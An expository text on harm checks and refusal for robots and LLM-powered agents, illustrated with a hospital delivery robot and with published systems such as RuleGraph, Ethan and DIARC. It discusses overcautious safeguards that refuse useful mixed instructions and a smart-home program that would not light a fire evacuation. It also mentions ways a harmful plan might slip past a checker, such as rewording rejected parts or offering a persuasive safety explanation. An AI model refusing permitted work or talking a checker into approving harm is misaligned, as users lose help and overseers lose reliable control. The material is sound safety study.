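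An alternative can avoid the blocked action and still cause the same harm. If a check blocks a robot from driving into a patient, the robot might push a cart into her instead. A dont-disturb constraint would prevent this if the planner could predict the cart's effect, because the constraint describes the result and not the action. The problem is harder when the harm is part of the instruction.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, address instructions that mix harmless and dangerous requests. One tells a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. Their system, RuleGraph, uses language models to find the part that the robot can safely do:

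1. It splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. If harmless parts become dangerous together, it removes the smallest group that breaks the combination.
2. It builds a goal from the accepted parts. For the oven instruction, the goal is to have the mitt on the counter.
3. It checks whether the goal itself would preserve the harm. If so, or if the goal is infeasible, the system refuses the instruction.
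4. It makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then combines the plans in stages until a single plan satisfies every rule.
5. If a plan still breaks a rule after seven attempts, it revises the goal and starts planning again. It refuses if the new goal is infeasible, unsafe or the same as the old one.

Three features make it harder for the harmful result to return. The goal check evaluates the state of the world that the robot would produce, so a new sequence of actions with the same ending should still fail. The component that writes the goal has access to the parts that the system rejected, which helps it avoid restoring them in different words. The component that evaluates the plans does not receive the planner's explanation of why they are safe, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a dangerous plan approved.

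In one test, the instruction was to move a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet to a closet shelf, which would disable the detector. RoboGuard, an existing safeguard, had a rule against switching the detector off but none against moving it, and it turned the new location into a safety requirement. RuleGraph found no safe goal and refused.

Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and another safeguard, SafePlan. They used 70 wholly harmful instructions and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless and harmful requests. A system handled an instruction correctly if it completed all the harmless parts and none of the harmful ones, or refused when every part was harmful.

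| Result | No safeguard | RoboGuard | SafePlan | RuleGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful set: harm in final plan | 98.57% | 5.71% | 2.86% | 0% |
| Harmful set: handled correctly | 1.43% | 82.86% | 94.29% | 98.57% |
| Longer set: harm in final plan | 100% | 9.28% | 5.15% | 0% |
| Longer set: handled correctly | 0% | 16.49% | 19.59% | 83.51% |

The other safeguards did well on the first set, where refusing was always correct, and badly on the second, where refusing usually discarded useful work. RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate set, so its safety record did not come from refusing everything.

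Taheri and colleagues then replaced the separate plans with one plan that had to satisfy every rule from the start. The system still handled 67.01% of the longer instructions correctly, but two of the 97 final plans contained the harm. This suggests that most of RuleGraph's advantage over the other safeguards came from splitting the instruction and building a safe goal.

After RuleGraph evaluates the parts of an instruction, it drops any safety rule that would make an accepted part impossible. If it has wrongly accepted a dangerous part, it may drop the rule that would have caught the error. The later goal check might still detect the danger, but Weld and Etzioni's order of priority is safer because a goal can never remove a dont-disturb constraint.

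The zeros are also less conclusive than they look. The researchers wrote the longer instructions themselves. They tested only symbolic plans, made of actions such as "walk", "grab" and "open", so the results don't include the errors a real robot makes when it sees and moves. Even if the instructions were representative, a system that fails about 3% of the time could plausibly produce no failures in 97 attempts. Taheri and colleagues do not claim that RuleGraph can prevent every attack.

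### The delivery robot's first decision

The delivery robot tests R1 first, vetoes it and records the patient's presence in the main corridor as the reason.

It then looks for a repair. It cannot disavow the collision, because the collision has not already happened. To confront the danger, it would have to get the patient out of its path, but it has no rule for doing that, and hurrying her might make her fall. It cannot evade the harm, because it has nothing that would make a collision harmless, such as thick padding. So it refuses R1 and tests R2.

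R2 has an expected harm of 0.04, which is below the limit, so the robot takes the main corridor slowly. A robot that filtered the whole conflict set would make the same choice. R4 would fail, at 0.5, and R3 would pass, at 0.05, but the ordinary priority order puts R2 ahead of R3.

R2 also has the lowest expected harm, but the robot would still choose it if R3 were slightly safer. Ranking the remaining rules by expected harm would add little here, because the robot's estimates are too rough to show which of the two is safer.

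R1 stays vetoed while the robot moves slowly down the corridor. If the patient reaches her room and the robot observes that the way is clear, it can test R1 again and perhaps finish the trip at normal speed.

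## Choosing when every available rule would harm someone

Suppose the service corridor is locked and a cleaner has just mopped the main one. The delivery robot takes longer to stop on a wet floor, so the probability of a slow bump rises to 0.15 and R2's expected harm rises to 0.30. R3 is unavailable, R1 is at least as dangerous as before, and R4 still has an expected harm of 0.5 because waiting may make the dose late. The expected harm of every remaining rule is therefore above the limit of 0.1.

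One policy is to refuse every harmful action. If the ban covers only movement, the robot rejects R1 and R2 and waits. If it also covers harm by inaction, waiting is banned too, but the robot still stands still because no permitted action is left. The other policy is a least-harm choice, in which the robot takes the action with the smallest predicted harm when no action is harmless, here R2. Winfield's robot made this kind of choice when it bumped into a human to keep her out of a hole.

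R2's advantage is fragile, though. If the true probability of a bump were 0.25, R2 and R4 would be equally harmful. The wet floor could also make a bump more harmful. Suppose a fraction *f* of bumps makes the patient fall, and a fall scores 8, like a collision at normal speed. R2's expected harm is then 0.15 × (2 + 6*f*), which exceeds the expected harm of waiting once *f* is above about 22%.

### When a ban on small harms prevents a rescue

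Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home program that would not evacuate people from a fire in the dark. The program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad results. Lighting had a utility of −1 because it used electricity, and people's safety had a utility of +10. The total was positive, but the principle also forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People needed light to find their way out, so the program treated the use of electricity as a means to their safety and ruled out the evacuation.

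The program's developers wanted it to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, and they could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that the electricity is no longer a step towards the rescue. They doubt that asking people to approve the program's values would have exposed the problem, because each value looks reasonable by itself.

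A system that chose the least harmful option would have turned on the lights. A threshold that permits trivial harms can also prevent this kind of mistake, but it doesn't help the system choose when every option exceeds the threshold.

### Ranking plans by the concerns they violate

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for BDI agents to choose the least harmful option. Their earlier paper on unmanned aircraft, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a prototype, a programming language called Ethan.

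Ethan uses ethical reasoning only as a fallback. Normally, the agent follows plans that its programmers wrote, which the method assumes are ethical. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried one and it failed, the agent requests new plans from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate, and the agent chooses the plan with the least serious violations. If that plan also fails, the agent excludes it and chooses again.

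A concern is an outcome to avoid, such as a collision with a person. Concerns are ranked, and violating a higher-ranked one is worse. The ranks depend on the context, because moving an aircraft ten metres to the left may endanger people when it is on the ground but not when it is in the air. Designers therefore write a separate list of ranked concerns for each phase of flight.

To compare two plans, the agent:

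1. finds the worst concern that each plan violates, and prefers the plan whose worst concern has the lower rank;
2. if those ranks are equal, prefers the plan that violates fewer concerns of that rank;
3. if the numbers are equal too, repeats the comparison at the next rank down.

If the plans never differ, they are equally ethical.

In one of the test cases, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three routes:

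| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The worst ranks are 2, 3 and 4, so the aircraft turns left. Turning left puts more concerns at risk than going straight (two rather than one), but the number of concerns matters only when the worst ranks are equal.

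That happens in another case, where the aircraft is low on fuel and has to land. A field with people in it carries a rank 5 risk. An empty road and a field with power lines each carry a rank 4 risk to critical infrastructure. The field with power lines also carries a rank 3 risk to objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

### What the proof covers

Dennis and her colleagues tested the agent with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. In their test case, another aircraft approaches head on and may appear or disappear at any moment. The agent turns right, as the rules of the air require. If that fails, it can turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing, and the check covered both success and failure for each of these.

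For each concern, the checker confirmed that the agent chose a plan that violated it only when every other untried plan violated something at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. In her slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) describes two further checks. One covered every combination of violations, and the other varied the available landing sites to confirm that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was free.

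The 2016 paper claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the prototype, programmers hard-coded the external planner's answers for each scenario. If a real planner overlooked the member of staff, the aircraft might turn right and hit her, and the proof would still be valid.

The proof also does not check whether the ranking is right. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the code printed for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in reverse, with 4 for the agent's own aircraft and 1 for the manned one. This is probably a mistake, since the agent turned left. But an aircraft using those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could still confirm that it had followed its ranking.

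### Many small violations against one grave one

Under this ranking, no number of small violations can outweigh a more serious one. This avoids a flaw in the delivery robot's additive scale, on which six slow bumps score 12 and so count as worse than a death, which scores 10.

However, the ranking is based only on whether a plan might violate a concern, not on how badly or how probably. Landing in a field with one person therefore ties with landing in a field with fifty, since each counts as one violation of "do not collide with people". Because people outrank hardware, the aircraft would destroy itself and a row of runway lights to avoid even a tiny chance of brushing against someone.

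Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say that researchers do not yet understand how far a system should record the severity of an impact and the uncertainty about it. Dennis's 2023 slides still list risk and uncertainty as future work.

The delivery robot's choice depends on how finely its designers divide the concerns. If they write a single concern about hitting people and rank it above late medicine, the robot waits. If they rank the outcomes by severity, a late dose (5) is worse than a slow bump (2), so the robot takes R2. But it would still take R2 if the chance of a late dose fell to 1 in 1,000, even though the expected harm of waiting would then be only 0.005.

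The designers could instead combine the ranking with a probability limit for each level of severity, and count a violation only when its probability exceeds that limit. The robot would then rank the remaining violations and use expected harm to settle ties. A remote chance of a collision would no longer determine the choice, and small harms could not together outweigh a death. But a tiny change in an estimate could move a risk across its limit and reverse the decision.

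### Stopping before an action and partway through

An aircraft without brakes cannot stop, and one that is low on fuel can circle only until the fuel runs out. Stopping can also cause harm, so the robot should score it like any other action.

If the delivery robot aborts before it leaves the pharmacy, a nurse can still collect the medicine. If it aborts halfway down the corridor, the medicine is locked inside a robot that may be in the patient's way. If it has already begun to cross in front of the patient, finishing may be safer than stopping. The designers need to identify the last point at which stopping is still safer, so that the robot can check again before passing it.

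In *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (2007), Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues argue that agents in changing environments must handle failed tasks gracefully, whether they decide to abort or another agent asks them to. Their *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (2008) adds a way to suspend a task and reconsider it. Suspension would suit a robot when a patient who has stopped to rest blocks its path, because the robot keeps the delivery as a goal.

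A holding state is safe if the robot can stay in it for as long as the hold may last without pushing anyone's expected harm above the limit. A stationary robot may be safe in an alcove but not in the middle of the corridor. The robot also needs enough battery power to call for help and to move if someone has to get past.

By this test, R4 is not a safe holding state here even if the robot waits in an alcove, because the expected harm from a late dose is 0.5. A hold that is safe for ten minutes may be unsafe for an hour, so the robot needs a time limit and a plan for when it expires.

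### A lunar rover that holds

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach on a simulated rover at an uncrewed lunar base, where the hazards are to equipment and cargo, not people. A language model proposes the rover's plans, and a separate program decides which actions the rover may carry out.

In one mission, a power unit has failed and the only spare module does not work. The rover could take a good module from a unit that is still running, but this would permanently damage the connector, so it needs permission from Earth. The program applies a different standard to actions that the rover cannot undo:

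- A reversible action may go ahead unless the program knows that one of its conditions is false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only when measurements have confirmed every condition.

If a condition is unknown, the program looks for the least demanding set of measurements that would settle it, often a 5.7-second serial-plate reading. If no measurements can settle it in time, or controllers on Earth refuse permission, the rover enters a "certified hold". An ordinary halt shows only that the rover has run out of procedures, but Huang and colleagues prove that when the rover enters a certified hold, no policy that relies on confirmed knowledge could carry out the blocked action during the rest of the mission.

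The certificate applies to the blocked action and does not establish that holding is harmless. While the robot holds, the power unit stays broken, which may be tolerable at an empty base. In a hospital, a robot could hold with a valid certificate while a patient goes without urgent medicine.

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with two others based on existing planning systems. The K-replanner rule requires confirmation before every action. The FF-Replan rule allows any action whose conditions are not known to be false. An action is hazardous if it is irreversible and is carried out when at least one of its conditions is false.

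| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Successful runs | Median time compared with the fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' rule | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1.10 |
| K-replanner | 0% | 25 of 27 | 1.50 |
| FF-Replan | 7% | 24 of 27 | 1.13 |

The first column of results comes from 21,000 simplified trials of each rule, and the others come from a detailed physical simulation. Confirming only the irreversible actions was as safe as confirming everything, and much faster.

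The K-replanner rule also trapped the rover in some trials. The rover could not read a label without an empty gripper, and it could not put down what it was holding unless it knew a shelf was free. Because the rule required certainty before every action, the rover could not gather the information it needed to act.

The FF-Replan rule needed Earth's permission to remove the module, but in all but one of 28,000 trials of the repair with no spare, it removed the module before Earth replied. Earth would have refused in about half of the trials. Huang and colleagues' rule never removed the module without permission.

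The program took no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, but that result depends on every conclusive reading being true and nothing changing between the last check and the action. Under those assumptions, the proof already guarantees the result, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works as designed.

About 0.7% of sensed values in the detailed simulation were wrong, but the rule still allowed no hazardous action in 58 runs. It held back 23 irreversible actions whose conditions were unconfirmed, including 19 that the language model had proposed without prompting from the researchers. When Huang and colleagues added false readings to the simplified trials, they found no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, 2 in 1,000 trials at 5%, and 4 in 1,000 at 10%.

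A hospital corridor is a harder case, because a patient can step into the robot's path just after a sensor has found it clear, and the robot cannot confirm in advance that R2 will not cause a bump. If its designers treated every possible injury as irreversible, the lunar rule would make the robot stay still, as a ban on harmful movement does. The rule is a careful form of refusal and does not help the robot choose between harms. But it gives the robot a reason to gather easily obtained information first, such as whether the patient is about to sit down.

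### When to ask a person

The robot should ask a person when every option exceeds the limit and an answer can arrive in time. Asking matters most when the options are close, as R2 and R4 are, or when the person can do something the robot cannot. A nurse could unlock the service corridor, help the patient to a chair or carry the medicine herself. These new options may be more useful than her opinion on whether to use R2.

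Earth sets 925 seconds into most missions and a reply takes about 308.5 seconds, so the lunar rover has to send its request to Earth within the first 616.5 seconds. In one run, the language model proposed asking at 723.5 seconds, and the program went straight into a hold because the reply would have come too late.

The delivery robot can calculate its own deadline:

latest time to ask = *D* − *d* − *r*

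*D* is the time the medicine is due, *d* is how long the trip under R2 takes, and *r* is how long staff usually take to reply. After that, the robot should still alert staff, but it may have to decide before they answer. The aircraft with no brakes has no time to ask anyone, so its designers have to decide the ranking in advance.

While it waits, the robot can do useful, reversible work. The lunar rover removes the failed module from the dead unit while its request travels to Earth, but does not touch the live one. The delivery robot could move to an alcove near the main corridor, keep watching the patient, and test R1 and R2 again if she leaves or the floor dries.

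The planner should also keep working after a veto. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a governor, a component that can veto a military robot's actions. When it intervenes, it must notify the planning system so that the system can replan, and it must also alert the human operator.

The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody replies. If the robot keeps waiting, a staff shortage can make the dose late even though nobody decided to delay it. It would be better for the robot to call staff at once and wait only until the last moment when it could still deliver the medicine on time under R2. If nobody has answered by then, it should predict the outcomes again. If R2 is still the least harmful rule, the robot should set off slowly and keep checking as it goes.

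## Explaining a refusal and handling the reply

When the delivery robot waits and calls staff, it has to give a reason, because they would not know how to help from a message such as "Unable to proceed". It then has to handle their reply, which might be a new fact, a promise or the same order again.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The table applies them to the delivery robot when someone tells it to take the main corridor at normal speed.

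| Condition | What the robot asks | Reason it gives if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | "I don't know the way to that ward." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "One of my wheels has jammed." |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "I'm carrying a more urgent dose to another ward." |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | "I take delivery orders only from hospital staff." |
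| Permissibility | Would it break a principle? | "A patient is in the corridor and I might hit her." |

Briggs and Scheutz built an early version of these checks into DIARC, their software architecture for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The program runs the checks in a slightly different order and stops at the first failure:

1. It looks for a script or plan that would achieve the goal. If there is none, the robot replies that it does not know how.
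2. It works out whether the robot should adopt the goal, given its role and its principles. If not, it looks up the facts that blocked the goal and turns them into a reason.
3. It starts the action. If the action fails, the robot reports the cause, or says only "Sorry, I cannot do that" if the program has no record of one.

If nothing fails, the robot says "Okay". The second step depends on this rule:

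obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*)

Robot *α* adopts goal *φ* if it has an obligation to achieve *φ* and no permission to leave *φ* undone. A request from a supervisor creates the obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if pursuing it is unsafe, meaning it could harm any agent, including the robot itself.

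This rule excuses the robot from obeying a dangerous order but does not forbid the action. That is enough for a robot that acts only on orders, but the delivery robot also chooses rules for itself, so it still needs the veto. The word "possibly" sets no minimum probability, so R2 would count as unsafe even on a dry floor.

If a robot stops checking at the first failure, it can give a short reason but may hide other problems. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a demonstration of a later version of DIARC in which a person asks a robot without legs to do a squat. The robot says it does not know how, so the person teaches it the sequence of raising its arms, crouching, standing up and lowering its arms. When the person asks again, the robot says it does not know how to crouch. In urgent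 cases, the robot should report every obstacle that staff could remove, so that a nurse does not unlock the service corridor and only then discover that the robot's battery is flat.

A robot that checks whether it can do something before checking whether it would cause harm can also give the wrong impression when it refuses. If someone tells a robot without arms to push a patient over, "I don't know how to do that" implies that it would if somebody taught it. Jackson, Wen and Williams suggest in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a robot should sometimes give the moral reason alongside its inability or instead of it.

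### The robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their checks with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk. The robot sits down and stands up when a person tells it to, and the person then tells it to walk forward. It accepts the goal because it is programmed to walk and the person has the authority to give the order. But its sonar detects no surface ahead, so the action fails, and the robot says that it cannot walk forward because "there is no support ahead".

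The person repeats the order. The robot's beliefs now include the missing support, so this time the order fails at the second step, before the robot tries to move. The robot answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch it. The robot says "Okay", and when the person gives the order again, it walks off the edge.

The robot drops its refusal because Briggs and Scheutz's safety rule allows exceptions. If there is no support ahead and the robot has no exception on record, it infers that walking a metre could harm it. The promise supplies an exception, so the robot can no longer infer harm and has no reason to refuse.

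The robot's first explanation, that there is no support ahead, is better than its second, that the action is "unsafe". A person who knows the specific danger can offer to catch the robot or turn it round. When a person repeats an order, a robot should give a more specific reason, because the repetition suggests that the first explanation did not work.

The demonstration is a poor model for a hospital, though. The program doesn't check whether the person is ready to catch the robot. If the person's promise is false, only the robot falls, but if a nurse wrongly assures the delivery robot that the patient will step aside, the patient gets hurt.

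### When a promise should count

A promise should lift a veto only if it changes the predicted outcome. "I'll take responsibility" does not make a collision less likely. "I'll walk her back to her room" does, if the speaker keeps the promise. Suppose that happens with probability *k*, and that the trip is then harmless. If the original expected harm is *H*, the new figure is

(1 − *k*) × *H*

The robot has to be surer of the promise when the action is more dangerous. R1 on a dry floor has an expected harm of 1.6, so the robot would need to be about 94% sure to bring the harm down to the limit of 0.1. For R2 on the wet floor, which has an expected harm of 0.30, 67% would be enough.

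A reply can also change the predicted harm of refusing. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, rewrites an Isaac Asimov story in which engineers send a robot to fetch selenium from an area with corrosive vapours. In the new version, the robot objects that the vapours may damage it. An engineer replies that without the selenium the crew cannot restore power and may die. The robot then goes ahead, although the vapours are just as corrosive, because refusing could be worse. If the delivery robot learned that the dose was more urgent than its records show, the expected harm of R4 would rise, but R1 would be no safer for the patient in the corridor.

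The robot should check a promise whenever it can. If the nurse says she will help the patient to a chair, the robot can wait until it observes the patient sitting down, and so rely on that observation rather than the promise. A promise such as "I'll stop her if she steps out" is harder to check, but the robot could at least confirm that the nurse is standing within reach of the patient.

When a robot cannot check what a person tells it, it has to decide whether to trust them. In another of Scheutz and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot refuses to walk backwards because it has no rear sensors. The person says the area behind it is safe, and the robot replies that it cannot know this "because I do not trust you". It accepts claims it cannot verify only from people on its list of trusted sources.

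Scheutz and colleagues recognise that this answer could offend people. They suggest the robot could instead explain that it accepts such facts only from specific people. They also warn against naming those people, because a stranger could then try to impersonate one of them.

Someone's authority to give a robot orders is separate from how reliable their information is. A hospital director who may be entitled to send the robot anywhere might have no idea who is in the corridor, while a visitor with no authority over the robot may have just walked past the patient. Scheutz and colleagues make a similar point about a robot in a supermarket, which may do well to listen when a stranger says an aisle is blocked.

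The robot can also accept warnings more readily than reassurances, because a false report of a child behind a door delays it only a little, while a false report that nobody is there may lead it to hit someone.

### How people respond to a refusal

An explanation is useful only if people take notice of it. Briggs and colleagues summarise a series of experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower when the participants arrived. It knocked down the others on request but protested when told to knock down the red one. If participants persisted, it showed signs of distress, and after three repeated requests it obeyed.

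When the robot first protested, nearly everyone sent it to another tower, except those who had left the red tower until last. Many later tried the red tower again. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all of its refusals.

The protest had a similar effect when the robot used text instead of speech, and when it had not built the tower itself. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) compared a small humanoid with a non-humanoid robot and found no significant difference in how people behaved. This is encouraging for delivery robots that don't look human.

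A hidden operator controlled the robots in these experiments, so the results are about people's reactions and provide no evidence that a robot could decide correctly when to refuse. The protests also combined an objection with a display of distress, and the only thing at risk was a tower of cans. The results still suggest that a harm check cannot rely on persuasion, because many people kept asking. Unlike the robot in the experiment, the delivery robot should not comply just because someone has asked several times.

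Jackson and colleagues tested how the wording of a refusal affects people's opinion of a robot. They recruited 60 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 58 who passed an attention check. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint or to look for money in the absent student's wallet.

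The robot refuses with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations and rated the harshness of each refusal on a scale from "not enough" to "too much".

| Request | Robot asks a question | Robot rebukes the student |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (about 89,000) |
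| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The numbers in brackets are Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit the stated result than the alternative. Values below 3 are weak evidence, so only the top right result is conclusive. Only that combination made the robot clearly less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of gentler refusals.

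In a follow-up with 118 participants, Briggs and colleagues varied the robot's apparent gender and the requester's gender. After a strong refusal, male participants liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. Participants also thought the robot should have been harsher towards the man. These preferences are about tone and do not justify a hospital giving men and women different safety information.

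Both experiments used videos of requests to cheat or pry, with nobody at risk of injury. A nurse who orders R1 may not know about the patient, so a rebuke would be unfair. A question is also a poor way to refuse in a hospital, because the nurse may just answer "yes" to "Are you sure I should use the main corridor?" The robot can avoid both problems by telling the nurse about the patient. Briggs and colleagues similarly expect that refusals will need to be direct and clear when there is a serious risk of harm, and brief when time is short, but they have not tested this.

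### Asking what the agent would do

Staff may want an explanation before anything has gone wrong. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that would let a safety inspector ask an agent why it cannot do something and learn which rule stops it. The paper's example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store.

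The design combines a BDI agent, which chooses the rover's plans, with a component called the Explainer. All the system's information either passes through the part that contains these two or is copied to it. The Explainer records sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan each event triggered.

These records are enough to explain a past action. If the rover was heading for waypoint B and went to waypoint C instead, the Explainer can find the rule against collisions and the belief that there was an obstacle on the way to B. It could also show the operator an image of the obstacle.

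Explaining why the rover would not do something takes more work, because there may be no past decision to look up. Suppose an inspector asks why the rover cannot go to waypoint X. The Explainer sends the agent the instruction to go there as a dry run. The agent goes through its normal reasoning without moving the rover, finds that it cannot carry out the plan, and returns the reason. The Explainer then reports that X is closer to a drum of waste than the rover is allowed to go.

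A hospital manager could use the same method to ask about R1, but the answer would depend on the robot's beliefs at the time. If the corridor were empty, R1 might pass, and the manager would learn nothing about how the robot treats patients. The robot would need to accept hypothetical facts, such as "suppose someone with a walking frame is ten metres ahead". Luckcuck and colleagues suggest running such queries in a simulated environment before connecting the agent to a robot.

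They had not built the system when they wrote the paper. They expect existing BDI agents would need changes to support dry runs, because the Explainer has to trigger the agent's reasoning about one particular plan.

### What an explanation should contain

A useful explanation of a refusal has five parts:

- **The action refused.** "I can't deliver the medicine" is too broad if the robot has ruled out only one route.
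- **The predicted harm.** Staff need to know who might get hurt and how, because a late dose and a collision call for different help.
- **The evidence.** If the robot reports a patient in the corridor, someone who can see that it is a laundry cart can correct the mistake.
- **The alternatives tried.** These stop staff from suggesting a route that the robot has already rejected.
- **What would change the decision.** This tells people what they can do to help.

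The robot already records most of this during its fallback procedure. It can also find out what would change the decision by rerunning the check with one fact altered, such as the door being unlocked or the patient being seated.

A robot that refuses should not give its full reasoning at once. Luckcuck and colleagues would vary the detail with the listener's role and the time available. Scheutz and colleagues' robots give a short reason first and more if someone asks. In one demonstration, a robot with its arms raised refuses to let go of a knife because "releasing it is unsafe". Its reasoning includes possible harm to the person in front of it, but its answer does not. The answer omits too much, because "I might drop it on you" takes no longer to say and is much more useful.

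### True reasons and plausible stories

An explanation can contain all five parts and still be false. Scheutz and colleagues take the reasons directly from the rule that blocked the action. When a person asks a robot for a mug that belongs to a woman called Ravenna, the robot finds a rule that using someone's property without permission is improper. The rule was triggered because the mug is Ravenna's and she has not given permission, so the robot gives those two facts as its reasons.

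They contrast this with systems that produce an explanation after the decision, with no guarantee that it gives the real cause. Suppose the delivery robot vetoes R1 because of the patient, and a separate program writes the explanation from a camera image. The program might detect the mopped floor and report that the robot stopped because the floor was wet. This sounds reasonable, but the robot will still refuse to move after the cleaner dries the floor, because it vetoed R1 to protect the patient.

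A dry run can expose such a mistake. If the robot removes the wet floor from its assumptions and still vetoes R1, the wet floor was not the whole reason. The floor might still have contributed, because the patient or the floor alone could be enough to block an action, so the robot should also test R1 with both removed.

A robot that follows explicit rules can still give a false explanation for a refusal. In Briggs and Scheutz's original system, programmers hand-wrote the function that matched a failed goal to a reason. If they later changed the safety rules and forgot to update that function, the robot could refuse for one reason and report another.

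A robot's explanation can also describe its decision accurately but be wrong about the world. If the robot mistakes a laundry cart for a patient, "I stopped because there is a patient in the corridor" correctly explains the veto, but there is no patient. If the robot used a neural network to identify the object, the record may show only that the network classified it as a person, not why. The robot should therefore say "I detected a person" and offer the camera image. Scheutz and colleagues add that a robot should admit when it has not had time to consider an action thoroughly.

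### The delivery robot's message

With the service corridor locked and the main corridor wet, the robot has decided to call staff and wait for as long as it can still deliver on time. Suppose the medicine is due at 11:00 and the slow trip takes eight minutes, so the robot has to leave by 10:52. It sends this message:

> I'm at the pharmacy with the ward's 11:00 medicine. I haven't taken it down the main corridor because I detected a person with a walking frame there and the floor is wet. I might bump into them even at low speed. The service corridor is locked. Could someone unlock it, help the person to a chair, or collect the medicine? If nobody replies by 10:52, I'll check again and may set off slowly.

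Staff can learn from the last sentence what will happen if they do nothing. The message leaves out the expected harm, but the robot can report the 15% chance of a bump if someone asks. An engineer who investigates later can read the full record.

The robot then has to work out what each reply changes:

| Reply | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "I've unlocked the service corridor." | Predicts R3's outcome again, and confirms that the door is open when it gets there |
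| "I'm helping her to a chair." | Waits until it observes her sitting down, then tests R2 again |
| "The ward can wait until noon." | Confirms that the speaker can change the delivery time, then lowers the expected harm of waiting |
| "Just go." | Keeps its predictions, because it has learned nothing new about the corridor |

The choice between R2 and R4 was close, so a nurse with authority over deliveries can reasonably settle it in favour of R2 by saying "Just go". The robot should then go slowly and keep watching the patient. It should not treat her order as permission to use R1.

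## Testing the check and finding its failures

A harm check can fail because its predictions are wrong, or because it makes a bad choice from correct predictions. Engineers need to know which happened before they can repair the check. If the delivery robot predicts a 2% chance of a bump under R2 when the real chance is 30%, a better rule for choosing will not help. Tests are the only way to find out how often the predictions are wrong, though formal proof can rule out bad choices.

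### What a proof covers

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine as a short program that they could check formally. The program filters the available actions for one class of actor at a time, starting with the class whose safety has the highest priority. For each class *c* and action *a*, it adds up the severities of the predicted outcomes:

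*S*(*c*, *a*) = Σ severity(*o*), over every outcome *o* that *a* has for class *c*

The check keeps the actions with the lowest total, then filters them again for the next class. Suppose two actions would bump a human, which scores 4, and a third would let her fall into a hole, which scores 10. The first pass drops the third action. If one of the other two would also put the robot in the hole, the second pass drops it. The robot's ordinary controller then takes whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

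To test the filter by itself, Dennis and colleagues replaced the simulator with a program that assigned outcomes at random. For each of four abstract actions, the human could fall, the robot could fall, the human could collide with something and the robot could collide with something, in any combination. A model checker examined all 65,536 (16⁴) possible cases and confirmed that the filter selected an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action would have done so too.

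The proof has a gap because the random outcomes never included more than one collision involving a human. A collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, so bumping three people scores 12, and the filter would let one person fall into the hole instead.

The same filter did badly in a small simulated world. Dennis and colleagues built a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre, and placed a robot and two "humans" along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, they proved that the robot saved either human whenever she was in danger and it had a clear path to her. But when they calculated the probabilities with a second program, they found that the first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell with a probability of 71.875%.

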